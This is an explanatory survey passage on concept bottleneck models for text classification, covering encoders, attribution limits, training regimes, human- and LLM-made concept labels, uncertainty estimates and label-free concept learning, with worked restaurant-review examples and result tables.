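# Concept bottlenecks for explaining the predictions of text classifiers

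## What a concept bottleneck is and what it is meant to show

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that predicts in two steps. It first scores the input on a short list of concepts, which are properties a person can understand, and then computes the label from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be "good food" and "slow service", and the label "positive" or "negative". A reader who wants to know why the model called a review positive can look at the scores, or change one and see whether the label changes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, working with x-rays and photographs of birds. Researchers have since applied it to text, and the literature has grown quickly. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?*, two date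 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### How an ordinary text classifier works

Most of these text classifiers use an encoder, a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector of numbers. The best-known encoder is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), whose smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special classification token in front of them, and passes the sequence through its layers, where each token's vector takes in information from all the others. The classification token's vector after the last layer, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version, serves as the hidden representation of the whole text.

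For each class, the prediction head then multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. It converts the class totals into probabilities. With two classes, the head has 1,536 weights, which are the only new parameters the task requires. Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples, adjusts these weights together with all the encoder's parameters.

Encoders of this kind are old by the field's standards but not obsolete. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced an updated version, ModernBERT, in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, on the grounds that such models take little compute to run and often match specialised large language models at classification.

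Anyone can check the arithmetic of the head, but its 768 inputs have no names. An obvious way to name an input is to collect the texts that give it its highest values and see what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For input 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were all about the meaning of a song, those from Wikipedia opened with a date and described an event, and those from a corpus of novels showed characters producing a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked coherent on its own, but across 25 such inputs, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per input over four corpora.

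Annotators found a pattern about as often in the sets of sentences for randomly chosen directions in the same space, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers, as in the sets for individual numbers (82% and 80%). They found one in 14% of the sets of random sentences. A coherent-looking list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a number stands for a concept. The experiment used BERT before any fine-tuning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions along which the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily, so the hidden representation has some readable structure, although it cannot be read one coordinate at a time.

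### What importance scores for words offer

A popular alternative leaves the hidden representation unchanged and scores each input word by how much it contributes to the prediction. Some methods alter or remove words and measure the effect on the output; others use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for such explanations, gives the example of an emotion classifier that assigns "joy" to "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", where "thrilled" gets the highest score. These methods are attractive because they work on a finished classifier, usually within seconds, and don't require a list of concepts chosen beforehand.

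Their weakness is that different methods give different explanations. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, as summarised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the position nor the identity of a token was related to the label. The top scores still clustered on particular positions and tokens. On ModernBERT, one gradient method very often gave the first position the top score, while another spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Because both methods explained the same models, any quirks of those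 models can't account for the difference, so at least one method must have added a bias.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods with two properties usually considered desirable. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and, where a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone relying on such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing when predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. A positive score does not imply that it would, nor does a score of zero imply that the feature is irrelevant. The proof assumes a flexible class of models, and on a linear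 model most attribution methods give the right answer. Where no reliable method exists, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again.

Even with better methods, a high score on "cold" would not show whether the word counted against the soup or the dining room. Poché and colleagues describe a practitioner whose emotion classifier makes errors even though the highlighted words all look plausible; only an analysis by concepts shows that the model separates "fear" and "sadness" poorly.

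### The two functions and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues write the model as a composition of two functions. The function g maps an input x to k numbers, one for each concept, and f maps those k numbers to the label, so that the prediction is

f(g(x)).

In a text classifier, g consists of the encoder and a concept layer, which turns the hidden representation into one score per concept, and f is the prediction head. Converting an existing network only requires resizing one layer to k units and adding a penalty that ties each unit to its concept. The concepts can vary in kind. For hate speech, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) mentions topics or targets such as "personal threats" and features of language such as irony.

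In this original form, every training example needs a label y and a value for each concept. At test time the model needs only the text. There is more than one way to fit the two functions to such data.

Under *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept values from the input, and f learns separately to predict the label from the true concept values. At test time f then receives the estimates from g, which differ somewhat from the values it was fitted to. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way but afterwards fits f to the estimates, errors included. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

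Σᵢ [ T( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ Cⱼ( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ].

The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts, cᵢⱼ is the true value of concept j for example i, T is the penalty for a wrong label, and Cⱼ is the penalty for a wrong value of concept j. The positive weight λ sets how heavily concept errors count relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept penalties vanish and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As λ grows without bound, the result approaches sequential training.

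The choice of training regime affects both label accuracy and the meaning of the concept scores. On the bird photographs, where the model had to pick one of 200 species by way of 112 attributes, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test images, against about 24% for the other two regimes and 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training lowers the label error by letting the concept scores shift towards whatever helps predict the label. On the knee x-rays, with λ as low as 0.01, replacing the joint model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their named concepts well. The independent model was a little less accurate than the others on the x-rays without intervention, but the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values. A low label error therefore does not establish that the concept scores mean what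 they should, and setting λ is partly a decision about whether to protect label accuracy or the meaning of the concept scores.

### Why the concepts have to lie on the path

Researchers can also look for concepts in a classifier trained without them. One post hoc method is to fit a probe, a small extra model that estimates a concept from the classifier's hidden representation. Another is to look for a direction in the space of hidden representations that corresponds to the concept, and measure how sensitive the prediction is to movement along it.

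In an ordinary classifier with a probe, the head computes the label from the hidden representation h, and the probe separately computes a concept estimate c from h. Changing c does not change the label, because the head does not use c. In a bottleneck, the head receives only c, so the text can influence the label only through c. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) notes that a post hoc concept can therefore describe a model's internal state quite well and still play no part in its output.

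Koh and colleagues point out that even a probe that predicts a concept well gives no clear way to edit h so that only that concept changes, since the same numbers carry other information too. Their probes were also less accurate than the bottleneck models, getting about 9% of the bird attributes wrong compared with 3%. These results come from images, and text encoders may represent the relevant concepts in a form that is easier to extract, but the argument about the path does not depend on how accurate the probes are.

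Placing the concept scores on the path to the prediction ensures that they matter to the prediction, but showing that a unit labelled "service" responds to service requires separate evidence. In the model of Ranjbar and colleagues, for example, training uses no human concept labels, and the units are named afterwards.

### A restaurant review, worked through

Suppose a reviewer praises the dumplings, complains about an hour's wait, and says little about the bill. A concept layer gives the review a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, where higher is better for the restaurant. The head then computes a weighted sum of these scores and adds a constant (the bias) of −1.8.

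| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Service | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A concept's contribution to the total is its score times its weight. The contributions sum to 2.35, and adding the bias gives a total of 0.55, called the logit. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a logit z into a probability, here 0.63 for "positive". Because this head is linear, attribution is unproblematic, and the contributions show exactly how much each concept added to the logit.

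These contributions still need careful interpretation. Service contributes +0.30 although the reviewer was unhappy with it, because the scale starts at zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same service score would be −0.6. With a weight of 0.75 and a suitably higher bias, the model would make identical predictions for every review, but service would contribute −0.45. A contribution is always relative to a zero point, and its sign may reflect only the choice of that point.

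Changing a concept score by hand and recomputing the prediction, which is called an intervention, avoids the ambiguity. Raising the service score from 0.2 to 0.9 increases its contribution from 0.30 to 1.35, the logit to 1.60 and the probability to 0.83. With a good service score, the classifier would therefore predict "positive" more confidently, as measured by either the logit or the probability. Lowering the food score from 0.9 to 0.6 instead would reduce the logit to −0.05 and the probability to 0.49, just enough to change the label to "negative".

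Both operations concern the model, not the restaurant. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses knee swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting its swelling score may improve the prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis. In practice, people mainly use these operations to correct scores they can see are wrong and to locate errors. If the classifier had called this review negative, one could check whether the concept layer had scored the food wrongly or the head had weighted accurate scores badly.

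The table does not show how the model arrived at the 0.9. That score still comes from the same encoder with its millions of parameters, which is why Knab and colleagues speak of "selective interpretability". They also state that the design assumes the concepts capture everything in the text that bears on the label. When they do not, the model either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in the concept scores, a problem known as leakage.

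### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use six text datasets. Three come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). AG News has 120,000 training texts, each the title and description of a news article, sorted into four topics. DBpedia has 560,000 Wikipedia titles and abstracts, sorted into 14 classes. Yelp Polarity has 560,000 reviews, with one or two stars counted as negative and three or four as positive.

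*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of language tasks, includes SST2, which has 67,000 training examples from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of the same name, with 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or as "neutral". It is by far the hardest of the six datasets in number of categories, and the rarest emotions have few examples. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents Civil Comments, which contains nearly two million online comments rated for toxicity, roughly rudeness or disrespect that would make someone leave a conversation. For 450,000 of them, the dataset also records which identity groups they mention. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil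 Comments dataset* (2023) counts only about 8% of the comments as toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right 92% of the time.

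## Training a concept layer on human or machine labels

A supervised concept layer needs a value for each concept in each training text, but most text classification datasets come with class labels only. Labelling 10,000 reviews for 20 concepts takes 200,000 judgements. Researchers have paid people to make these judgements, asked a large language model to make them, or measured how similar each text is to a short phrase naming the concept. The choice of method affects the price, and it also affects what a concept score means, because the layer learns to reproduce whatever its labels record.

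### Restaurant reviews with human labels

Few text datasets have human labels for concepts. One that recurs in this literature is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else the same, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is labelled positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the text expresses no view of it. Five workers labelled each text and rated it from one to five stars. If each worker judged all four aspects, labelling just four concepts took about 300,000 judgements.

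In a toy example, a diner praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. Food and ambiance are labeled positive, service negative, and noise unknown, and the rating is four stars. The rating falls to two if the review is rewritten to make the lobster terrible, and rises to five if it is rewritten to make the waiter friendly. Abraham and colleagues built pairs of original and rewritten reviews like these to test explanation methods. A method predicts how much a classifier's output would change if, for example, the service were better, and running the classifier on the rewritten review gives the actual change. Most of the methods they tested could not beat a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspect labels and uses the classifier's output on it.

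### Adding a chatbot's labels to human ones

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a bottleneck on part of CEBaB, then extended the human labels with ChatGPT. They call the architecture CBE-PLM, for "concept-bottleneck-enabled pretrained language model", and the extended training method C3M. Their figures on the quality of machine labels are for 2023 chatbots.

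Tan and colleagues expected that resizing one of the encoder's own layers, as Koh and colleagues had done, would damage the hidden representation, so they left the encoder intact and added a projector after it:

ĉ = σ(Wz + b).

Here z is the hidden representation, W has one row of weights for each concept, b is a vector of constants, and σ is the logistic function, so each score lies between 0 and 1. With BERT's 768-dimensional z and four concepts, W has 3,072 weights. A linear head then computes the label from ĉ.

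Each concept has a single score, so "negative", "unknown" and "positive" must all lie on one scale. When Tan and colleagues set a concept by hand, they use the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of its training scores for these values, respectively. A review that never mentions noise is therefore placed halfway between complaint and praise, as if it had expressed a mild opinion of noise.

Joint training gave the best accuracy of the three regimes described earlier, on both labels and concepts. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which stops learning under the other two regimes once it has fitted the concepts.

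C3M adds both concepts and texts. Tan and colleagues gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4) the existing concepts and asked what other features matter in judging a restaurant or a movie. For restaurants, it suggested nine, including price and waiting time. They dropped parking, Wi-Fi and suitability for children, which fewer than 10% of the texts mention. That left ten concepts, counting the original ones. To label a text for a concept, they asked ChatGPT to choose "positive", "negative" or "unknown" after showing it one human-labeled example of each.

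ChatGPT agreed with the human labels in 69% to 79% of cases for the restaurant concepts and in 60% to 73% for the movie concepts. High agreement is less impressive when most of the human labels are "unknown". For noise, 78.7% of them are, so a labeller that always answered "unknown" would have done slightly better than ChatGPT's 77.7%. ChatGPT's 78.7% agreement for service is much more informative, because only 48% of those human labels are "unknown".

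To limit the damage from wrong labels, C3M trains on mixtures of texts, a technique called concept-level mixup. It pairs each text i with a text j drawn from the whole pool, draws a random λ between 0 and 1, and sets λ′ to the larger of λ and 1 − λ. It then mixes the hidden representations, the concept labels and the class labels in the same proportion:

z′ = λ′zᵢ + (1 − λ′)zⱼ, c′ = λ′cᵢ + (1 − λ′)cⱼ, y′ = λ′yᵢ + (1 − λ′)yⱼ.

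Suppose λ′ is 0.8, a person labelled the food in text i as positive (1), and ChatGPT labelled the food in text j as negative (0). The target for the mixture is 0.8. If ChatGPT was wrong and text j praised the food, the target should have been 1, so the error shifts it by 0.2 instead of 1. Because λ′ is at least one half, text i always makes up at least half of the mixture, and the training loss can weight mixtures where text i is human-labelled separately from the rest. In the best runs, the two groups had equal weight.

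The restaurant experiment used 1,755 human-labelled training texts from CEBaB and 2,000 machine-labelled Yelp reviews. The movie experiment used only 100 human-labelled reviews and 1,000 machine-labelled ones. The results with BERT, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training texts and model | Restaurant rating | Restaurant concepts | Movie sentiment | Movie concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled, ordinary BERT | 68.8 | – | 80.5 | – |
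| Human-labelled, bottleneck | 67.3 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
| Enlarged, ordinary BERT | 71.8 | – | 98.9 | – |
| Enlarged, bottleneck without mixup | 68.2 | 89.6 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Enlarged, bottleneck with mixup | 70.6 | 94.4 | 98.2 | 94.9 |

On the restaurant reviews, simply adding the machine labels lowered concept accuracy by four points, and mixup more than made up the loss. Most of the gain on the movie reviews, from 77.4% to 98.2%, seems to come from having 1,000 more reviews with class labels, although Tan and colleagues present the gain as a success for machine-made concept labels. Ordinary BERT uses no concept labels, yet it rose from 80.5% to 98.9%.

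ChatGPT also labelled much of the enlarged test data, so a concept accuracy of 94% partly measures agreement with ChatGPT. Many of the added concepts are "unknown" in over 80% of texts, which makes high accuracy easy to reach.

Concept labels did help a weaker model. The score of an LSTM, an older and smaller kind of network, rose from 40.6% to 56.5% on the restaurant ratings when it was also trained on human concept labels.

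### Asking a language model about every text

If a language model can label the training texts, it can also label new ones, so there is no need to train a concept layer. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) took this approach with Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs) in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. GPT-4 proposes the concepts and measures them in every text, including each new text to be classified.

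A concept in a TBM has a name, a description, a question, a set of permitted answers with guidance on when each applies, and a number for each answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. GPT-4 must quote the passage that supports its answer.

The search for concepts starts from an empty list and runs for 30 rounds:

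1. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model predicts badly.
2. Show them to GPT-4, together with a description of the dataset and the existing concepts, and ask for a new concept that would tell them apart.
3. Have GPT-4 revise the proposal, for instance if its question is ambiguous.
4. Measure the new concept on the training texts and refit the prediction head.
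5. Keep the concept if performance on a random sample of 100 training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

Two reviews might both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one has three stars because the menu is short and the other has five. If "food quality" and "atmosphere" are the only concepts, both reviews have the scores (+1, +1), so no prediction head can give them different ratings. Adding "menu variety" as a concept makes that possible.

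The head is a logistic regression for classes or a linear regression for ratings, and training adjusts only its weights. A TBM therefore has no encoder in the sense used so far, and no layer that maps a hidden representation to concepts. GPT-4 has hidden representations, but the head receives only the numbers attached to its written answers. Fitting the head can't change how GPT-4 answers, which removes one of the risks of joint training. The search can still admit concepts that amount to the label itself. In a manual check of six datasets, Ludan and colleagues found this problem in 15% of the concepts and redundancy in 25%.

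They tested TBMs on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training and 250 test texts each. Three are for classifying sentiment, three are for predicting a rating or a hate speech score, and six cover other tasks, such as news topics, patents and fake news. The table gives averages, and lower is better for the three datasets with ratings or scores.

| Model | Sentiment, accuracy | Ratings, mean squared error | Other tasks, accuracy |
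|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | 0.896 | 0.671 | 0.745 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.593 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4 with up to ten examples | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| DeBERTa (a newer encoder), fine-tuned | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.718 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 1.123 | 0.671 |

The TBM's lead over BERT and DeBERTa is weak evidence that bottlenecks help, because a TBM also benefits from GPT-4's training. Prompting GPT-4 directly is a better comparison. The TBM's lead over GPT-4 on sentiment came mainly from a set of poems, where it scored 0.800 against GPT-4's 0.628. The two were within one point on the film and product reviews.

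The TBM did worst on fake news, with 0.755 against 0.950 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that such tasks don't break down into concepts with additive effects. Errors in measuring the concepts may contribute just as much to the gap. GPT-4 gave the same answer as crowdworkers 82% of the time on the CEBaB reviews but only 57% of the time on fake news, where it would assert that a text could be fact-checked without consulting any outside source.

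A language model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. For hate speech, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* avoids this by using the probability the model assigns to an answer as the concept score, instead of sampling an answer, which makes the score soft and repeatable. Its concepts are adjectives that social scientists selected by hand, so the language model only scores them.

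More recent work also revises concepts in response to errors. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, had a language model score customer-service dialogues from 0 to 4 on named dimensions, such as how far identity verification had progressed. One round of revision roughly halved the loss of a logistic regression that predicted what the customer wanted. Showing the language model only examples of the errors worked about as well as showing it both examples and error statistics. The study used 60 training and 30 development dialogues, so it only weakly supports the kind of loop that TBMs use.

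### Scoring concepts by similarity

CB-LLM does not require a question for each pair of text and concept. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced it for both classification and text generation. Despite the name, the main classifier uses an ordinary encoder, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Building it takes five steps.

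The first step is to ask ChatGPT, once per class, for concepts typical of that class. For DBpedia, 14 requests produced 476 concepts, or 34 per class on average. AG News has 216 concepts, SST2 has 208 and Yelp Polarity has 248.

Next, a sentence-embedding model E scores the texts. Such a model turns a sentence or passage into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of concept cⱼ for text x is the dot product

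Sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x).

Similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to whether a concept applies, since a complaint about prices and a compliment on them are both about prices. The third step therefore corrects the scores using the class label. Let y be the class of the training text and M(cⱼ) the class for which ChatGPT generated the concept. The corrected score is

S′ⱼ(x) = Sⱼ(x) if M(cⱼ) = y and Sⱼ(x) > 0, and otherwise S′ⱼ(x) = 0.

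Suppose a negative restaurant review scores 0.42 for "overpriced" and 0.38 for "generous portion sizes", a concept that belongs to the positive class. The correction keeps the 0.42 and replaces the 0.38 with zero, even if the reviewer praised the portions. This removes many wrong labels, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the class label.

In the fourth step, the encoder and the concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores. If g(x) is the vector of scores from the concept layer and D is the training set, training maximises

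(1/|D|) Σₓ sim( g(x), S′(x) ),

where sim is a variant of cosine similarity that cubes the entries first, so that large scores count for more.

The last step fits a linear head while the encoder and concept layer stay fixed, as in sequential training. Negative concept scores become zero first, because a negative score could mean either that the concept is absent or that its opposite is present. The head's weights W and constants b then minimise

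(1/|D|) Σ CE( W g⁺(x) + b, y ) + λR(W), with R(W) = α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α)½‖W‖₂².

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong class, and g⁺ is the scores without their negative values. ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalising it drives many weights to exactly zero. With α at 0.99, this term dominates the penalty. A head for DBpedia has 14 × 476 = 6,664 possible weights, far too many to read, so an explanation is only useful if most of them are zero or contribute little.

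The finished model classifies new texts without ChatGPT or the embedding model. Sun and colleagues report accuracy close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, and the correction by class adds about 3.5 points to accuracy on average.

The correction can't fix confusions within a class, and it doesn't guarantee that a score tracks its concept on individual texts. Sun and colleagues list the SST2 sentences that score highest for "clever and unexpected humor", and one is a complaint about comedy that relies on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye. The unit evidently responds to mentions of humour, whether or not the humour is clever.

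### What the labels cost

At one question for each text and concept, labelling the DBpedia training set with a language model would take

560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000 calls.

Sun and colleagues timed Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on a smaller version of the task. It took 8.75 hours to label 1,000 DBpedia texts, or about 0.07 seconds per question. At that speed, labeling the whole dataset would take some 4,900 hours, or more than 200 days. The embedding model scored the whole dataset in 1.66 hours. It encodes each text and each concept only once, for a total of 560,476 encodings, and the remaining 267 million dot products are simple arithmetic. Training the CB-LLM took another 9.2 hours, about the same as fine-tuning an ordinary classifier.

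The figure of 267 million calls assumes one concept per call. Putting all 476 concepts into a single prompt would reduce the calls to 560,000, but each answer would be much longer, and nobody in this comparison tested whether it would be as accurate. Labelling only a sample of the texts would take even fewer calls.

The next table compares the three methods at the sizes their developers used. The first two counts are estimates based on one question per text and concept.

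| Method | Labelling for training | Labelling for each new text |
|---|---|---|
| C3M, restaurant reviews | About 105,000 questions (8,113 texts, 13 candidate concepts), plus the human labels | None |
| TBM, one dataset | Up to 7,500 questions (250 texts, 30 concepts) | Up to 30 questions |
| CB-LLM, DBpedia | 14 requests for concepts and 560,476 encodings | None |

A TBM costs little to build, but using it is expensive because it calls GPT-4 once for each question about each text. At 30 questions per text, classifying 560,000 new texts would take 16.8 million calls. Ludan and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's measurements, which would in effect bring back the trained concept layer.

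### How far to trust a machine-made label

A concept score of 0.6 for good service can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The model may have seen too few similar sentences, which is epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with more training data. Or the sentence may be ambiguous, as in "The waiter was efficient, I suppose," which is aleatoric uncertainty and does not shrink with more data. The example comes from Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*.

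The CREDENCE model replaces the single concept layer with five that differ in design but share one encoder. For each concept, the lowest and highest of the five scores form an interval, and the variance of the scores measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on how human annotators labelled the concept, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

With a linear head, the intervals carry over exactly to the prediction. The lower bound of the logit uses the low end of each concept with a positive weight and the high end of each concept with a negative weight; the upper bound does the reverse. In the restaurant example from the previous section, the weights were 2.0 for food, 1.5 for service and 0.5 for price, with a bias of −1.8. Suppose that food now lies between 0.85 and 0.95, service between 0.1 and 0.4, and price at 0.5. The logit then lies between

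1.70 + 0.15 + 0.25 − 1.80 = 0.30 and 1.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 − 1.80 = 0.95.

Both ends are above zero, so the label stays "positive" wherever the true scores lie within their intervals.

On CEBaB, with RoBERTa as the encoder, the rank correlation between epistemic uncertainty and prediction errors was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary ensemble of bottlenecks. Even at 0.29, epistemic uncertainty is only a weak warning of errors. Aleatoric uncertainty correlated much more strongly with its own evaluation target, at 0.79 compared with 0.36.

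Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the model detects where people disagree. However, they measure disagreement by the share of annotators who chose "unknown", which in CEBaB means that the text expresses no view of the aspect. If all five annotators mark noise as "unknown", that share is at its highest even though they agree completely. The output may therefore mainly indicate whether a review mentions an aspect, which is different from ambiguity. That information is still useful, and it addresses the weakness of placing "unknown" halfway along a scale.

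The result also depends on human labels. The best alternative without the annotators' data reached 0.52. Mukherjee and colleagues could not test aleatoric uncertainty on SST2 because they had a language model label 20 concepts, and those labels include no record of disagreement.

CREDENCE trains on all the labels it gets. Another option is to discard doubtful ones before training, as Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, do for images. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in each picture and reports its confidence. The method keeps a concept if the confidence is at least 1 − λ. To choose λ, it uses a separate calibration set and three losses between 0 and 1, which are high when the kept concepts fit other classes too well, leave out much of what defines the class, or repeat one another.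 For each loss, it finds the smallest λ at which the average over the N calibration images is at most

α − (1 − α)/N,

where α is the highest acceptable expected loss. It then uses the largest of the three values of λ. With α at 0.1 and 1,000 images, the average has to be at most 0.0991. If new images are statistically interchangeable with the calibration images, the expected loss on them is then at most α.

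The guarantee holds but is limited, because none of the three losses compares a label with a human judgement. The method can therefore meet its targets and still keep a concept that is not in the picture. Li and Huai did not test it on text, which would need a replacement for the detector's confidence, perhaps the answer probabilities used for hate speech.

There is also direct evidence that including the certainty of a concept label helps with the final prediction. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) asked language models to classify images from lists of their attributes, without showing them the images. In half of the runs, each attribute came with a measure of how certain its source was. For bird photographs, this was the annotator's "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and adding it raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal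 weight, by 2 to 8 points. For photographs of places, where another model had scored the attributes, the gain was 6 to 26 points.

The certainty scores helped only when they were matched to the right attributes. On the photographs of places, correctly matched scores beat mismatched ones by 14 to 20 points. For skin lesions, the gain ranged from 9 points to almost nothing, depending on the language model. A prompted language model made the final decision in these experiments, so there are no weights showing how much each score counted. A linear head on soft concept scores can use the same information, and its arithmetic can be inspected.

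## Learning concepts from the classification task alone

Some designs use no concept labels. The model is trained only on texts and their class labels, and it must learn useful concepts while it learns to classify. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls the class labels a weak form of supervision for the concepts and traces the approach to the Self-Explaining Neural Network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018). Training without concept labels avoids the cost of annotating them and allows the model to learn concepts nobody thought of beforehand. However, it also removes the part of the training objective that ties each concept score to a meaning.

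### What class labels leave open

The task loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for any two sets of concepts that lead to the same predictions. In the restaurant example, food had a score of 0.9 and a weight of 2.0, and service had a score of 0.2 and a weight of 1.5, so together they contributed 2.10. A model could instead compute the sum of the two scores, 1.1, and their difference, 0.7. With weights of 1.75 and 0.25, these contribute 1.925 and 0.175, which also total 2.10, and the totals would match for every other review too. Readers might interpret "food plus service" as general satisfaction, but few would find "food minus service" useful.

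More generally, if an invertible matrix A transforms the concept scores c into Ac, a linear head with weights WA⁻¹ gives the same logits as W gives on c. Training on class labels alone therefore does not favour the readable scores over the transformed ones, so designers add other terms to the loss. The designs differ mainly in what those terms penalise.

### Excerpts, spans and phrases

The early designs tied concepts to pieces of text. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, used ten concepts, and for each one a recurrent network picks an excerpt of 3 to 10 words. The average of the excerpt's word vectors, s_c, gives the probability that concept c is present:

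p(z_c = 1) = σ(α_c · s_c),

where α_c is a learned vector. The model draws each z_c as 0 or 1, and a linear head predicts the class from these ten bits alone. In a business story, a phrase about retail sales might switch on one concept and "the government said" another.

To keep the concepts distinct, EDUCE trains a second classifier that receives an excerpt and must identify which concept it came from. This adds the loss

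−Σ_c z_c log p(c | s_c).

If two concepts select similar excerpts, the second classifier confuses them and the loss rises. This classifier needs no human labels, because each excerpt's label is the number of the concept that selected it. After training, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a new classifier on the excerpts and measured how often it predicted the right concept. The table gives both accuracies in per cent.

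| Training objective | DBpedia classes | DBpedia concepts | AG News classes | AG News concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 97.4 | 25.9 | 88.2 | 31.0 |
| Task loss and sparsity penalty | 96.5 | 44 | 86.3 | 56 |
| EDUCE | 97.0 | 82.4 | 87.5 | 78 |

Training on the task loss alone gave the best class accuracy, but the concepts were hard to tell apart. EDUCE's class accuracy was less than a point lower, and its concepts were much more distinct. However, the measure of distinctness is close to what EDUCE is trained to optimize, and distinct excerpts may not form an understandable concept. For one AG News concept, EDUCE selected "oil giant sibneft", "oil prices and" and a fragment with Broadcom's stock symbol. For another, it selected "his ever-growing swimming" and "launch of a video display chip". Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret the first concept as corporations and petrol, and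 concede that the second is less clearly defined.

Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, trained their model, ConRAT, to predict only whether a beer's overall rating was positive or negative. They then checked whether the concepts it had learned matched the passages that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate, taste or overall impression.

For each concept, ConRAT selects one span of fixed length, 10 or 20 words, and determines whether the concept is present. A recurrent network turns each span into a set of class logits, and the prediction uses a weighted sum of these. The concepts' contributions are therefore additive, but each is computed from the words in its span, not just from a single score for the concept.

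ConRAT has two extra losses. The first penalises overlapping spans. Let M be a matrix with a row for each concept and a column for each word, containing 1 where the concept selects the word and 0 elsewhere. With ℓ as the span length and I as the identity matrix, the penalty is

‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²,

the sum of the squared entries. Off the diagonal, MMᵀ counts the words that two spans share, so two ten-word spans with four words in common add 4² + 4² = 32. The second loss is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the spans. It is necessary because two spans can lie far apart in a review and both be about aroma.

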